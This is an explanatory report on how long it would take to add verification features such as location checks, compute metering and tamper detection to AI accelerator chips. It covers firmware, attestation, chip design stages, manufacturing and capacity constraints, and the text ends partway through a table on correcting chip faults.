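# How long it takes to add verification features to AI chips

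## Verification features, AI accelerators and the ways to add one to the other

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centers; Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design competing chips. A verification feature is hardware or low-level code, on or near the chip, that lets an outside party check claims about where the chip is, what it has computed, or whether anyone has opened it.

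Interest in these features comes from export control and diplomacy. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators, but exporters and officials had no reliable way to know who held a chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Rival states might also agree to limit how they train AI, but Petrie and Aarne argued in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that there may be no one they would all trust to look inside their AI programs. Chips that produce their own evidence could partly fill that gap.

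Laws and treaties specify dates, and estimates of how soon a verification feature could be ready range from months to almost eight years. Much of that range exists because people are answering different questions.

Three examples show the range of verification features. *Location verification* times a chip's signed replies to servers at known places, which puts an upper limit on its distance from each server. This can be enough to show, for example, that the chip is not in China, without revealing its address. *Metering* measures what a chip does (arithmetic operations, data moved, energy drawn) so that a developer can show that a training run stayed below a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act already attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and regulators depend on the developers' own figures, as Ansari noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).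 *Tamper detection* reveals that somebody has opened a chip or its housing. It gives no information about AI work by itself, but the other two features depend on it, because an owner who can open the chip and copy its secret key can sign false meter readings, and false location replies from another device.

### The parts of an accelerator

The machines delivered to a data center contain parts from several companies, and a verification feature could go into almost any of them. The main die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, it has 80 billion transistors. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the die and hold the model's weights and intermediate results. The die and memory share one package, which connects them with very fine wiring under protective layers, and the package sits on a circuit board. A network card links the board to the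 rest of the cluster. A management controller monitors power use and other physical conditions, usually over a separate network.

Data moves through these parts at very different speeds. By Petrie and Aarne's rough figures, the H100 moves 3 terabytes per second between die and memory, 900 gigabytes per second to neighboring GPUs, and 128 gigabytes per second over the standard connection that leads toward the wider network. A designer has to choose where along that path to put a meter. A meter at the memory could capture nearly the whole workload but would have to handle more than twenty times the traffic of one near the network card.

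Nvidia increasingly sells whole racks. Its NVL72 puts 72 GPUs of the Blackwell generation into one liquid-cooled unit. Each tray holds two boards, and each board carries two GPUs, a general-purpose processor and two network cards; separate trays hold the switches that connect all 72 GPUs. The 2026 successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps the count at 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors, and Nvidia advertises confidential computing across the full rack. (Confidential computing means hardware isolation that keeps data private even from whoever operates the machine.)

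Customers can swap some of these parts. Amazon uses its own network cards in its NVL72 systems, and the management controller in many servers is a plug-in module. So companies other than the GPU's designer can sometimes add a verification feature, which is important if the designer is slow or unwilling to do so.

### Firmware, keys and attestation

Several of these parts contain small processors. These run low-level code called firmware, which the manufacturer normally signs and can often replace after sale. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 such processors on each GPU. Network cards and management controllers also have them. High-bandwidth memory mostly does not, though its makers are trying to add some.

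The H100 uses secure boot, which means it runs only firmware signed with an approved key. Nvidia publishes only an outline of how this works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together the details by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the GPU and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. A small security processor starts first. The host computer then sends it the firmware for a second processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The security processor checks Nvidia's digital signature on that firmware before launching it.

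A companion measure, rollback protection, makes the chip refuse firmware older than the version on record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it critical to firmware-based rules that change over time. Without it, an owner could reinstall an older version.

Secure boot prevents an H100 from running firmware that Nvidia has not signed, so an independent laboratory can write firmware for location verification but needs Nvidia to sign it before the chip will run it. In a known attack on secure boot, someone with physical access to the board replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers have defenses against this, such as repeating the check several times, but not every chip includes them.

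The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds its secret keys and on which the other checks depend. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses on each H100, where only one security processor can read it. Another key, derived from identities embedded in the silicon, signs the attestation report, a statement about the GPU's identity and state that a remote party can check. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) distinguishes secure boot, which keeps unverified firmware from starting the GPU, from attestation, which gives an outside system cryptographic proof of the resulting state. It is unclear which security processor handles attestation, because an Nvidia talk named one and Nvidia's patents name another. Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect security, since both processors sit inside the trusted boundary. That is probably right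 for a cloud customer, but a foreign government that had to rely on the report would likely want to see the design.

Attestation is also only as reliable as the measurement being signed. H100s already have performance counters for arithmetic, memory traffic and other activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers use these counters for debugging and that the user can reset them. A signed reading from such a counter therefore proves little more than which chip produced it. A secure meter would need a count that the owner cannot alter.

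### Four routes

There are four ways to get a verification feature onto an accelerator.

| Route | What changes | Chips it can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Signed code on processors the chip already has | Existing and new | Signed replies for location verification |
| Retrofit | A module or housing fitted to a finished accelerator | Existing and new | A replacement network card that watches traffic; a tamper-evident enclosure |
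| New logic | Circuits in the next chip design | New only | A meter that the owner cannot reset |
| New packaging, sensors or process steps | How the factory makes or assembles the chip | New only | A sensing mesh built into the package |

Petrie and Aarne, who use a similar scheme, write that building the feature into the chip or board gives the best security and access to data, but it takes years, needs the manufacturer's help and cannot be added to chips already in service. Firmware is much faster to add but relies on whatever hardware security the chip already has. Retrofits fall in between. They depend less on the chip's designer, though an attacker may find it easier to separate an added module from the accelerator than to remove a feature built into the silicon. Petrie and Aarne also consider software on the host computer, which requires no change to the accelerator. It can document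 what ran, but it cannot stop the owner from running something else without the software.

They treat everything built into the accelerator as one category. For estimating time, it helps to separate new logic from new sensors and materials. A new block of logic can use circuits that the factory already knows how to make, while a new sensor or material may need a manufacturing step that nobody has yet tried at scale. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding new logic in the form of thousands of small security blocks scattered across upcoming AI chips, each of which would check separately for permission to operate. According to Ansari, each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of the transistors on an H100. The same line of research had earlier produced a firmware version, because that was the quickest way to get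 something working. The newer design is meant to remove the single points of failure that a skilled physical attack could target.

There are often several ways to add the same feature. For metering, Ansari describes three designs: adapt the existing counters, place a guarantee processor (a separate, auditable processor that watches the accelerator) inside a protective enclosure, or embed the thousands of small blocks. The first is the cheapest, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined opponent. As of April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as needing research and development, meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks working prototypes. Every H100 already counts its operations, but nobody has demonstrated a version that holds up when the chip's owner tries to falsify the count.

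There are fewer ways to add tamper detection. Firmware can only read existing sensors, so a chip manufactured without any way to sense intrusion needs a retrofit.

### Three dates

When someone says that a feature is "two years away", they could mean that by then it will have a working design, first ship in volume, or reach high coverage. A working design is a prototype or test chip that meets its specification. A feature ships in volume when customers can buy products with it in commercial quantities, and it reaches high coverage when most of the relevant computing power has it.

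Nvidia's Rubin generation illustrates the first two dates for an ordinary product. In January 2026 the trade outlet Wccftech reported that all six chips of the platform were back from the factory and in Nvidia's labs for testing. By June Nvidia said that production was ramping up and systems were shipping. The third date was still some way off, since the great majority of accelerators in service that month belonged to older generations. If Rubin had carried a new verification feature, a government relying on it would have had a working design and a product on sale, but almost none of the accelerators in service would have had the feature.

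Published estimates differ in which of these dates they measure to. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates 18 months to four years of technical effort by leading firms, which corresponds roughly to the first date. Petrie and Aarne measure to the third date. They guess that it takes one to four years to get a change into all leading accelerator designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

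The gaps between the dates depend on the route. A firmware update could reach high coverage soon after release if chip owners install it, because the chips are already in place. New logic starts from zero coverage when the first chips containing it ship.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that trusted execution environments, the protected regions of a processor that make confidential computing possible, are one to four years away. H100s have shipped with a single-chip version for years, but nobody knows how well current versions would resist a serious attack, so verification might still need new chips. The timeline therefore depends partly on which attackers the design must withstand.

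### Three adversary settings

The January 2024 CNAS report distinguishes three settings. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid discovery. In a *covertly adversarial* setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an *openly adversarial* setting, they spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered. An attacker here is anyone trying to get around the feature, which could be an otherwise respectable company avoiding a regulation.

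Existing chip security was mostly built for problems other than verification. Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the operator of the machine, and Gu and colleagues note that its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the wiring inside. A verification feature often has to guard against the chip's owner, who has physical access and as much time as they like. CNAS judged in its later working paper that the firmware checks on Nvidia's data center GPUs are probably not robust against someone with physical access.

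Signed replies from existing firmware may well be enough for location verification when a cloud company wants to prove it has kept its chips where it said. The company has a reputation to lose and little reason to attack its own hardware. A well-funded smuggling network could try to extract a chip's key and use it to answer the servers from a permitted country while the accelerator runs somewhere else. Tamper-evident housings would help if inspectors can visit from time to time, because the network would have to explain the damaged units. Evidence of tampering does not deter a state that has openly left an agreement. In that case, a location check can at most reveal that the chips have stopped answering.

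Metering is likewise less effective against uncooperative owners. Resettable counters are adequate among cooperative cloud providers but nearly worthless against an owner who wants to hide a training run.

Petrie and Aarne class AI companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries. They expect the risk of whistleblowers to limit any scheme to a few trusted employees, though they also cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens. A state secretly evading a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists, and might have helped design the feature it later attacks. The number of devices sometimes favors the defender, because a state that wants to escape a limit on training may have to break thousands, while a thief after a model's weights may need to break only one.

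Researchers disagree somewhat about how much protection against tampering is needed. Ansari argues for tamper-evident assurance of the kind that nuclear inspectors rely on, and regards absolute tamper-proofing as the wrong standard. That seems right for checking what has already happened in places that inspectors can enter, and Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is sufficient for verification. But they add that a promise about future use requires an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get past the safeguards. Such an enclosure is much harder to build, particularly around a chip that gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

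CNAS proposed working through the settings in stages. Firmware updates to exported chips would come first, as an extra precaution where the risk of diversion is high. Tamper-evident devices would follow where occasional inspections are possible. Later generations of chips would have stronger protection, so that inspections matter less. Each stage has its own working design, first shipment and coverage date, and the later stages must go through the ordinary process of chip design and manufacturing.

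## From specification to tapeout

The design half of that process starts with a list of requirements and ends at tapeout, when the designer hands the finished chip layout to the factory. For a large accelerator, it probably takes about two years. Petrie and Aarne note in a footnote that Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, and they cite only "some sources" for their estimate that a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout. Manufacturing and testing seem to take roughly the last year. Rubin took about five months to get from Nvidia's labs to customers, after some months at the factory.

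The table splits the two years into stages. The times are rough estimates, chosen to fit the two-year total and an industry survey in which verification took about half of project time. The stages overlap, so the months add up to more than 24.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Rough time | Cost of a change after this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Customers' needs, laws, limits on price and power | A list of what the chip must do | 2–4 months | Some redrafting |
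| Architecture | The requirements | A plan of the chip's blocks and the connections between them | 4–6 months | Several teams revise their blocks |
| RTL | The plan | Code that describes what the circuits do | 8–12 months | New code and repeated tests |
| Functional verification | The code and the plan | Evidence that the code does what the plan demands | About 12 months, alongside RTL and layout | Many tests run again |
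| Physical layout | The code, converted into logic gates | A position for every gate and wire | 6–9 months | Part of the layout starts over |
| Sign-off | The layout | Files for the factory | 1–2 months | New masks and another pass through the factory |

Small chips take much less time to design. *Managing Security Trade-offs Against Economics of Chip Design* (Leef, 2022) gives 9 to 12 months and at least $30 million for a simple system-on-chip, which combines a processor and its supporting circuits on one die. Rubin has two main dies, each about as large as the factory's equipment can print, so Leef's figures are best read as lower limits for Rubin.

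### Requirements and architecture

Suppose a government wants a computation meter with a signed total that the owner cannot reset. That description leaves most of the requirements open. Someone still has to decide whether an operation on 4-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, whether to count multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and who may read the total, since a reading could reveal something about a cloud customer's business. Engineers can't settle these points alone, and the regulators' share of the work could easily take longer than the few months in the table.

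Even the counter's width needs thought. A Rubin GPU can perform up to 50 quadrillion (5 × 10¹⁶) low-precision operations per second, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*. A 64-bit counter can count to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so at full speed it would overflow in about six minutes. Adding 32 bits would postpone the overflow by tens of thousands of years, and at this stage that means changing one line in a document.

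Architects then divide the chip into blocks and define what the blocks send to each other. The meter needs a small counter in or near each arithmetic unit, a route from those counters to the security processor, protected memory for the total, and a format for the signed report. It also needs a share of the chip's area and power. The total has to survive a power cut, but leading-edge logic chips generally lack rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power. The architects could store an encrypted total in a separate memory chip on the board, but then they must stop the owner from restoring an older copy with a lower count. Alternatively, an outside server could collect signed readings so often that a power cut loses little.

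This stage ends with the architecture freeze, after which the chip's main functions and interfaces no longer change. Hundreds of engineers then write different blocks at the same time, each relying on the neighboring blocks to behave as planned.

### RTL and functional verification

RTL (register-transfer level) code describes what the circuits do from one clock tick to the next. For the meter, engineers would write the counters, the logic that adds up their readings, and the lock that prevents a reset. None of these is difficult to write by the standards of accelerator design.

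Checking the design takes more work. Synopsys' *10 Tips for First-Pass Silicon Success in AI Chip Development* recommends a mix of methods. Simulation runs the code on test inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input. Coverage measurements show which parts of the design the tests have not exercised. Emulation runs the whole design on special hardware, fast enough to try real software before the chip is made.

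A meter suits formal verification quite well because its central property is simple: no command from the host computer may lower the count. But a proof covers only the meter itself. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that a block can be correct and pass every formal check, while the finished product still fails because of how its parts interact. For example, the team that designed the power management may not know about the meter, and their design might switch off an arithmetic unit before the unit has reported its last few million operations. A reset intended for error recovery might also clear a partial count.

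In the Semiconductor Engineering article *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification firm Axiomise, says that on project after project his firm finds, within two or three weeks, error cases that the designers mishandled because they had run out of time. Ordinary users would rarely notice such faults, but an owner trying to hide a training run would look for them. A verification feature therefore needs more testing of rare conditions than its size would suggest.

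### Layout and sign-off

Software converts the RTL into logic gates, and layout engineers use other software to place the gates and route the wires between them. They start with early versions of the RTL and repeat the work as it changes. Moving one block can lengthen wires elsewhere, and a signal on a longer wire may arrive too late for the next clock tick.

The meter raises another problem because, as Leef observed, engineers cannot determine how exposed a chip's secrets are to physical attack until a layout shows where the wires run. An attacker might use a probe or a beam, from above or below the die, to reach a wire that carries the signing key. Leef listed three remedies, from least to most disruptive: adding shielding shapes over the wire, shifting the shapes around it, or rerouting it. Leef's goal for automated tools was to block access to 90 percent of the chosen shapes with a 10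 percent penalty in performance, power and area. No accelerator company would accept that penalty across a whole chip, but it would hardly matter in a small meter.

At sign-off, just before tapeout, engineers check the finished layout for timing, power delivery and compliance with the factory's rules. After tapeout, any change to the circuits needs at least some new masks. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* estimates that a full set of masks for a 3-nanometer chip costs tens of millions of dollars.

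### The same request at three moments

A meter requested before the architecture freeze should barely affect the tapeout date. The architects reserve space and connections for it, and the verification team includes it in the test plan from the start. The company pays for some engineering time and a small area of silicon.

The time added during RTL work depends on what the chip already contains. Later Nvidia chips presumably keep the H100's performance counters and security processor. If the two are already connected, engineers might only need to block counter resets and add a signed reading of the counters, which could take weeks. If they need new counters inside the arithmetic units, they must change a block that the chip repeats many times and that its performance depends on. They would then have to repeat much of the design verification and layout, and a delay of several months would be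 unsurprising.

Microsoft's Braga accelerator shows how late feature requests can disrupt a chip's development. OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, asked for new features late in the process, and the additions made the chip unstable in simulation, according to TechSpot. Managers still insisted on the original design freeze, according to The Decoder, and resignations followed, with some teams losing up to a fifth of their members. Mass production slipped by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025). All three accounts rely on reporting by The Information. Microsoft was also short of staff, so it is unclear how much of the delay the new features caused.

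Shortly before tapeout, a chip company would almost certainly refuse a request to add a meter. Designers often scatter a few unused gates across a layout so that they can repair small mistakes, such as a faulty signal, without moving anything, but they could not build a meter from these gates. The company would have to reopen the layout and repeat sign-off, or ship the chip without the meter and rely on whatever firmware can do.

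Chip designers often include a switch that disables a risky feature if it malfunctions, which would let them ship a hastily tested block. In a meter, the switch creates a new weakness, because an owner who finds it can turn off the count. To prevent this, the manufacturer would need to make the setting permanent before the chip leaves the factory, and could then no longer disable the block if bugs appeared.

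Much of the resistance to late changes comes from the cost of delay. The Next Platform estimates that Nvidia took in about $190 billion from server parts in 2025, or nearly $16 billion a month. A delay would cost Nvidia only part of that revenue, since customers would keep buying the previous generation. But shipping a new generation a few months late would still cost far more than any plausible engineering bill for a meter.

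### How often projects run late

Many chip projects run late even without new regulatory requirements. The main public evidence is a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells chip design software, runs every two years with Wilson Research Group. The latest edition, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on conventional chips and 284 on FPGAs, whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. Most projects were behind schedule, and functional verification took roughly half of project time.

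In 2022, 66 percent of conventional chip projects were late, according to *Part 12* of Siemens EDA's report on that year's survey. Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist, told Semiconductor Engineering that the share had reached 75 percent by 2024.

Some of that increase may come from a change in who answered. Until 2022, Siemens EDA recruited participants from industry lists, including members of its own training site. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that since 2024 an outside firm has supplied the participants and screened them for relevant experience, and it advises caution about exact comparisons between results from before and after the change. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) described that year's 597 participants as a random sample from industry lists. The 2026 edition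 is probably the most reliable recent one, since participants skipped far fewer questions than in 2024.

Estimates of the verification workload also vary. SemiWiki's summary of the 2022 survey put it at about 70 percent of total time, steady since 2008. Foster wrote in 2025 that 60 to 70 percent of engineering effort belongs in verification. A company that sells verification tools has an interest in high estimates, but even the lowest figure, about half, would mean a year of verification in a two-year design.

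The survey covers many kinds of chips, and Nvidia has far more experience than most participants, so the 75 percent figure does not apply directly to Nvidia. The 2026 sample did, however, include an especially large number of processor and AI accelerator projects. Anyone setting a date for a new hardware feature should expect the host chip to be late, perhaps by a few months, even if the feature is ready on time.

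Changing specifications often cause trouble. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that 70 percent of respins (corrected versions of a chip that go back through the factory) involve design errors due to changes in the specification. The number is hard to interpret because he doesn't separate changed specifications from misunderstood ones. Both problems would be more likely for a meter if the definition of an "operation" were still being negotiated during RTL work.

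### A new chip every year

Nvidia releases new data center products every year, even though each takes about three years to develop, because it works on several at once. A company that starts one three-year project each year has three in progress at any time. While one team prepares a chip for mass production, another verifies its successor and a third plans the one after that. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) attributes the yearly releases to thousands of engineers and a supply chain planned years ahead.

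Microsoft planned its accelerators in the same way. The Decoder reports that the company had scheduled Braga and two successors for 2025, 2026 and 2027, too close together to design one after another.

Nvidia releases AI chips every year but introduces a new architecture only every two years. Blackwell came out in late 2024 and Rubin in 2026, and Feynman should follow in 2028. In the years between, Nvidia sells enlarged versions. The Next Platform describes Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, as doubling the GPU dies in each package from two to four. Tom's Hardware likewise expects mainly more GPUs per rack in 2027 and entirely new architectures in 2028. A meter that needs new circuits fits most naturally into a new architecture.

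Nvidia's public plans looked stable in November 2026. Kerravala reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, confirmed Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028, and said that supply agreements run through the end of the decade. Rubin Ultra's new rack, Kyber, may be late. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis said that the rack had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not address the rack, Shilov notes in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026). A late rack would not by itself reopen the chip's design, but it might give Nvidia time to make a revised version if it wanted one.

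We can guess from these dates which chip generation could still include a meter specified in December 2026. The last two columns are inferences based on three years from design to rollout, with tapeout about a year before shipment.

| Generation | Public date | Probable stage in December 2026 | Room for a new meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | Shipping | Finished | None in hardware |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Close to tapeout or past it | Almost none |
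| Feynman | 2028 | RTL and verification | Possibly, if it can use existing counters and connections |
| Next new architecture | Not announced; about 2030 on the current pattern | Early planning, or not yet begun | Yes |

Feynman is the uncertain case. If it ships in the second half of 2028, a three-year schedule would put its architecture freeze in 2026 and its tapeout in the second half of 2027. On a two-year schedule, the freeze might still be a few months away. The longer schedule seems more likely because Nvidia put Feynman on its public roadmap in 2025 and announced in early 2026 that the chip would use stacked dies and custom memory. Those choices affect nearly every block, so the architects had presumably made a lot of progress by then.

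The 2030 date could also be too pessimistic. Nvidia has published nothing beyond 2028, but The Next Platform expects a Feynman Ultra, and Nvidia sometimes adds logic in the years between new GPU generations. For example, its roadmap has a line of inference chips based on Groq's technology, which gains support for a new number format in 2027 and ports for Nvidia's own chip-to-chip links in 2028. Adding a self-contained meter might be a change of similar size. That would make 2029 possible if Nvidia revises the GPU die for that year's product instead of packaging more copies of the old one.

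### Do major changes take two to three years?

People who doubt that chipmakers could meet a short legal deadline often say that major architectural changes take two to three years. The support for this influential estimate is thin. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the claim without naming anyone who makes it, and Petrie and Aarne's three-year figure also comes from unnamed sources.

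The public record is broadly consistent with it. Nvidia first named Rubin in June 2024 and shipped systems two years later, and work must have begun before the announcement. Feynman, if it arrives on time, will come about three years after it first appeared on the public roadmap. A company's first AI chip can take longer. The Decoder dates Microsoft's Maia 100 to 2019, when the company meant it for image processing, and Microsoft unveiled it in late 2023.

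Adding a meter would be a smaller job than what chip designers call a major architectural change, because it would leave programmers' instructions alone. When Nvidia moved from its Pascal generation to Volta in 2017, it replaced the instruction set and reworked how the chip schedules its threads. Nvidia's Bryan Catanzaro told AIwire (2017) that Volta was "a completely different processor". If a team can design an entire simple chip in 9 to 12 months, as Leef reported, it could probably design a meter in less, although agreeing on the specification and testing the design by attacking it would take additional time.

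But the meter can only ship when its host chip does. On a three-year schedule, the architecture freeze falls about two and a quarter to two and a half years before shipment, so a meter requested just before the freeze takes that long to reach the first products. If the request comes just after the freeze, the meter has to go into the next new architecture, which ships two years later, more than four years after the request. If requests came at random times, the average wait would be a little under three and a half years. Two to three years is therefore a fair estimate for a well-timed request but too short for most others, unless the chipmaker accepts a late change or adds the meter to a product released between new architectures.

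A chipmaker could shorten the wait by acting before any law exists. Its architects could include wider counters, a protected connection to the security processor and a little spare memory in the next design now, which would cost very little. Regulators could then settle the rules for counting while the chip is in development, and the chipmaker could add much of the remaining logic in firmware.

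## From tapeout to volume shipment

At tapeout, the meter exists only as part of a design file. It takes about another year before customers can buy accelerators in volume. Manufacturing takes roughly half of that time, and the chipmaker spends the rest on testing and corrections or waiting for equipment and parts that other companies also want.

Chipmakers rarely publish times for single stages, so half of the rows below are rough estimates. Some stages overlap.

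| Stage | What happens | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask making | Specialists write the pattern of each layer onto a plate | 2–4 weeks | Estimate |
| Wafer processing | The factory builds the transistors and then the wiring | About 4 months | Industry figure for 2-nanometer chips |
| Wafer test | Machines touch each die with fine probes to find the bad ones | About 1 week | Estimate |
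| Packaging | Good dies join memory stacks in one package | 3–6 weeks | Estimate |
| First power-on | Engineers start the chip and load its firmware | Days | Estimate |
| Testing and qualification | Engineers look for faults and stress samples for weeks | About 5 months | Rubin's public dates |
| Server integration | Manufacturers fit chips into boards, trays and racks | About 2 months, alongside testing | Meta's public dates |
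| Production ramp | Output rises to commercial quantities | 3 months or more | TSMC's record in 2016 |

The first four rows add up to 5 to 6.5 months if nothing overlaps. According to a Taipei Times story (2025) about Meta's first AI training chip, a typical "tape-out" (here meaning the whole first trip through the factory) takes 3 to 6 months and costs tens of millions of dollars. Older processes and special treatment for the first wafers probably explain the lower end of that range.

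### From masks to a working product

A mask carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The factory uses light to print that pattern onto a wafer, a disk of silicon that holds many copies of the chip, then etches the wafer, adds material and moves on to the next layer. According to older figures from Semiconductor Engineering, an average factory takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take 0.8. At the average pace, a 28-nanometer chip with 40 to 50 layers takes six to eleven weeks. A 5-nanometer chip could have 100 layers, which would take 100 to 150 days.

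*Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a similar, more recent figure of 120 days for typical 2-nanometer production. The figure comes from Rapidus, a Japanese startup that has a reason to make its rivals look slow, since it promises production in 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders. Rapidus plans mass production only in 2027 and has not yet shown that it can meet these times. But if 15 days is physically possible, a wafer in an ordinary factory spends most of its four months waiting for the next machine.

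After wafer test, the good dies go to packaging. Most large accelerators use a TSMC method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which places the dies and their memory stacks side by side on a thin connecting layer. At some point in this part of the process, the manufacturer must also load the secret key used to sign a meter's readings. Nvidia already loads keys for the H100, so a new meter might add almost no time. A company that has never loaded keys would first have to set up secure equipment.

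When the first packages reach the lab, engineers power them on and spend several months testing them, including checking whether the meter's count matches workloads of known size. Qualification runs at the same time. One common stress test runs sample chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and adding engineers cannot shorten it.

Rubin went from the lab to customers in five months. That looks too short for all this plus a new batch of wafers, since wafer processing and packaging alone take about that long. Nvidia must have started many of the production wafers by the time the samples arrived, or very soon after. Chipmakers often take this risk, which saves months if the samples work, but a serious fault can mean scrapping the unfinished wafers.

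Companies that install their own chips can move quickly from testing to deployment. *Meta's Custom AI Chip Timeline Just Got More Interesting* (Curry, 2026) says that Meta's fourth in-house chip had reportedly done well in early tests by July 2026, and that the company hoped to have it in its data centers by September. The factory can also raise output quickly if it has the machines. McLellan (2016) wrote in *Moore's Law Slowing?* that TSMC was able to go from nothing to 60,000 wafers a month within one quarter. In 2026, however, wafers are in short supply, and so are other inputs.

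### Waiting for capacity

The case of Nvidia's H20, a weaker accelerator designed for the Chinese market, helps to separate processing time from waiting time. When the US government banned its sale there in April 2025, Nvidia canceled its orders and gave up its reserved production slots, which TSMC assigned to other products, according to TrendForce (2025). The government reversed the ban in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that making new chips from scratch could take nine months, Dunya News reported.

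The H20 was a finished design, so those nine months include no design work, mask-making or debugging. Wafer processing for a chip of its generation should take 14 to 21 weeks by the layer arithmetic above, and wafer test and packaging another four to seven. That leaves two and a half to five months of waiting. This estimate is crude, and Huang may have had commercial reasons to make H20s sound scarce. Still, it suggests that a chipmaker without reserved capacity can spend about as much time waiting for capacity as on wafer processing.

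Packaging was the tightest bottleneck in 2026. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Better quality control would add little capacity, because yields for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, already exceed 98 percent (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*). TSMC needs more machines, which take at least seven to nine months to arrive. CoWoS output could reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to market rumor (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Outside packaging firms that work with TSMC are also expanding (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

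Memory is another constraint. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) considered high-bandwidth memory as a possible bottleneck for Nvidia's H200, alongside wafers and packaging. All About Industries sees the shortage in AI hardware moving toward memory, connecting layers and substrates. High margins in the memory business also suggest that buyers are desperate for supply. In July, Wei joked about being jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin, when TSMC's own was about 68 percent.

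The shortage will probably outlast any chip now close to tapeout. In October Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow (Zheng, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). In July he had said that demand should stay very strong until 2029 or 2030.

How much this affects a verification feature depends on whose chip it is in. A meter takes up very little silicon and needs no extra memory stacks, so the chipmaker can produce it in factory slots it has already booked. Chen (2026) found in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Nvidia and Apple hold most of TSMC's advanced capacity. If Nvidia has to correct a new chip, it can probably use part of its reserved capacity to make the previous generation. Smaller companies have less flexibility. Design firms in Taiwan, Europe and the United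 States told Liu (2026) that the packaging and testing shortage was worse than they had expected (*IC design firms race to secure packaging capacity*).

A separate guarantee processor could use an older, cheaper manufacturing process, which might avoid the queue, but accounts differ on how tight that market is. In July, TSMC called demand for most older processes "not that strong". Two weeks later, Chen (2026) reported in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that factories running such processes were raising prices as the shortage spread. Anyone planning to make such a processor in large numbers should get a supplier's commitment before promising a date.

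Moving to another factory is slow unless the company has prepared for it. Wei said that it takes about five years to choose a manufacturing technology, try it on test chips, prepare capacity and ramp up, though TSMC has an obvious interest in customers believing this. Tesla prepared its AI5 chip for two manufacturers, and the Samsung version taped out several months after the TSMC one, according to *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026). But each version needs its own layout and masks, and security reviewers would have to examine both because the layout affects how exposed a meter's signing key is to physical attack.

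### Three ways to correct a fault

Suppose the first chips come back with the fault described earlier, in which power management switches off an arithmetic unit before the unit reports its last few million operations. The chipmaker can fix this by changing the firmware, the wiring, or the whole chip.

| Correction | What it can change | New masks | Time until corrected chips are in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
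| Firmware workaround | Behavior that firmware already controls | None | Days to weeks |
| Metal layers only | Connections between existing gates | A few | 2–4 months with held wafers, 5–6 without |
| Full mask set | Anything | All of them | 6–10 months, including redesign |

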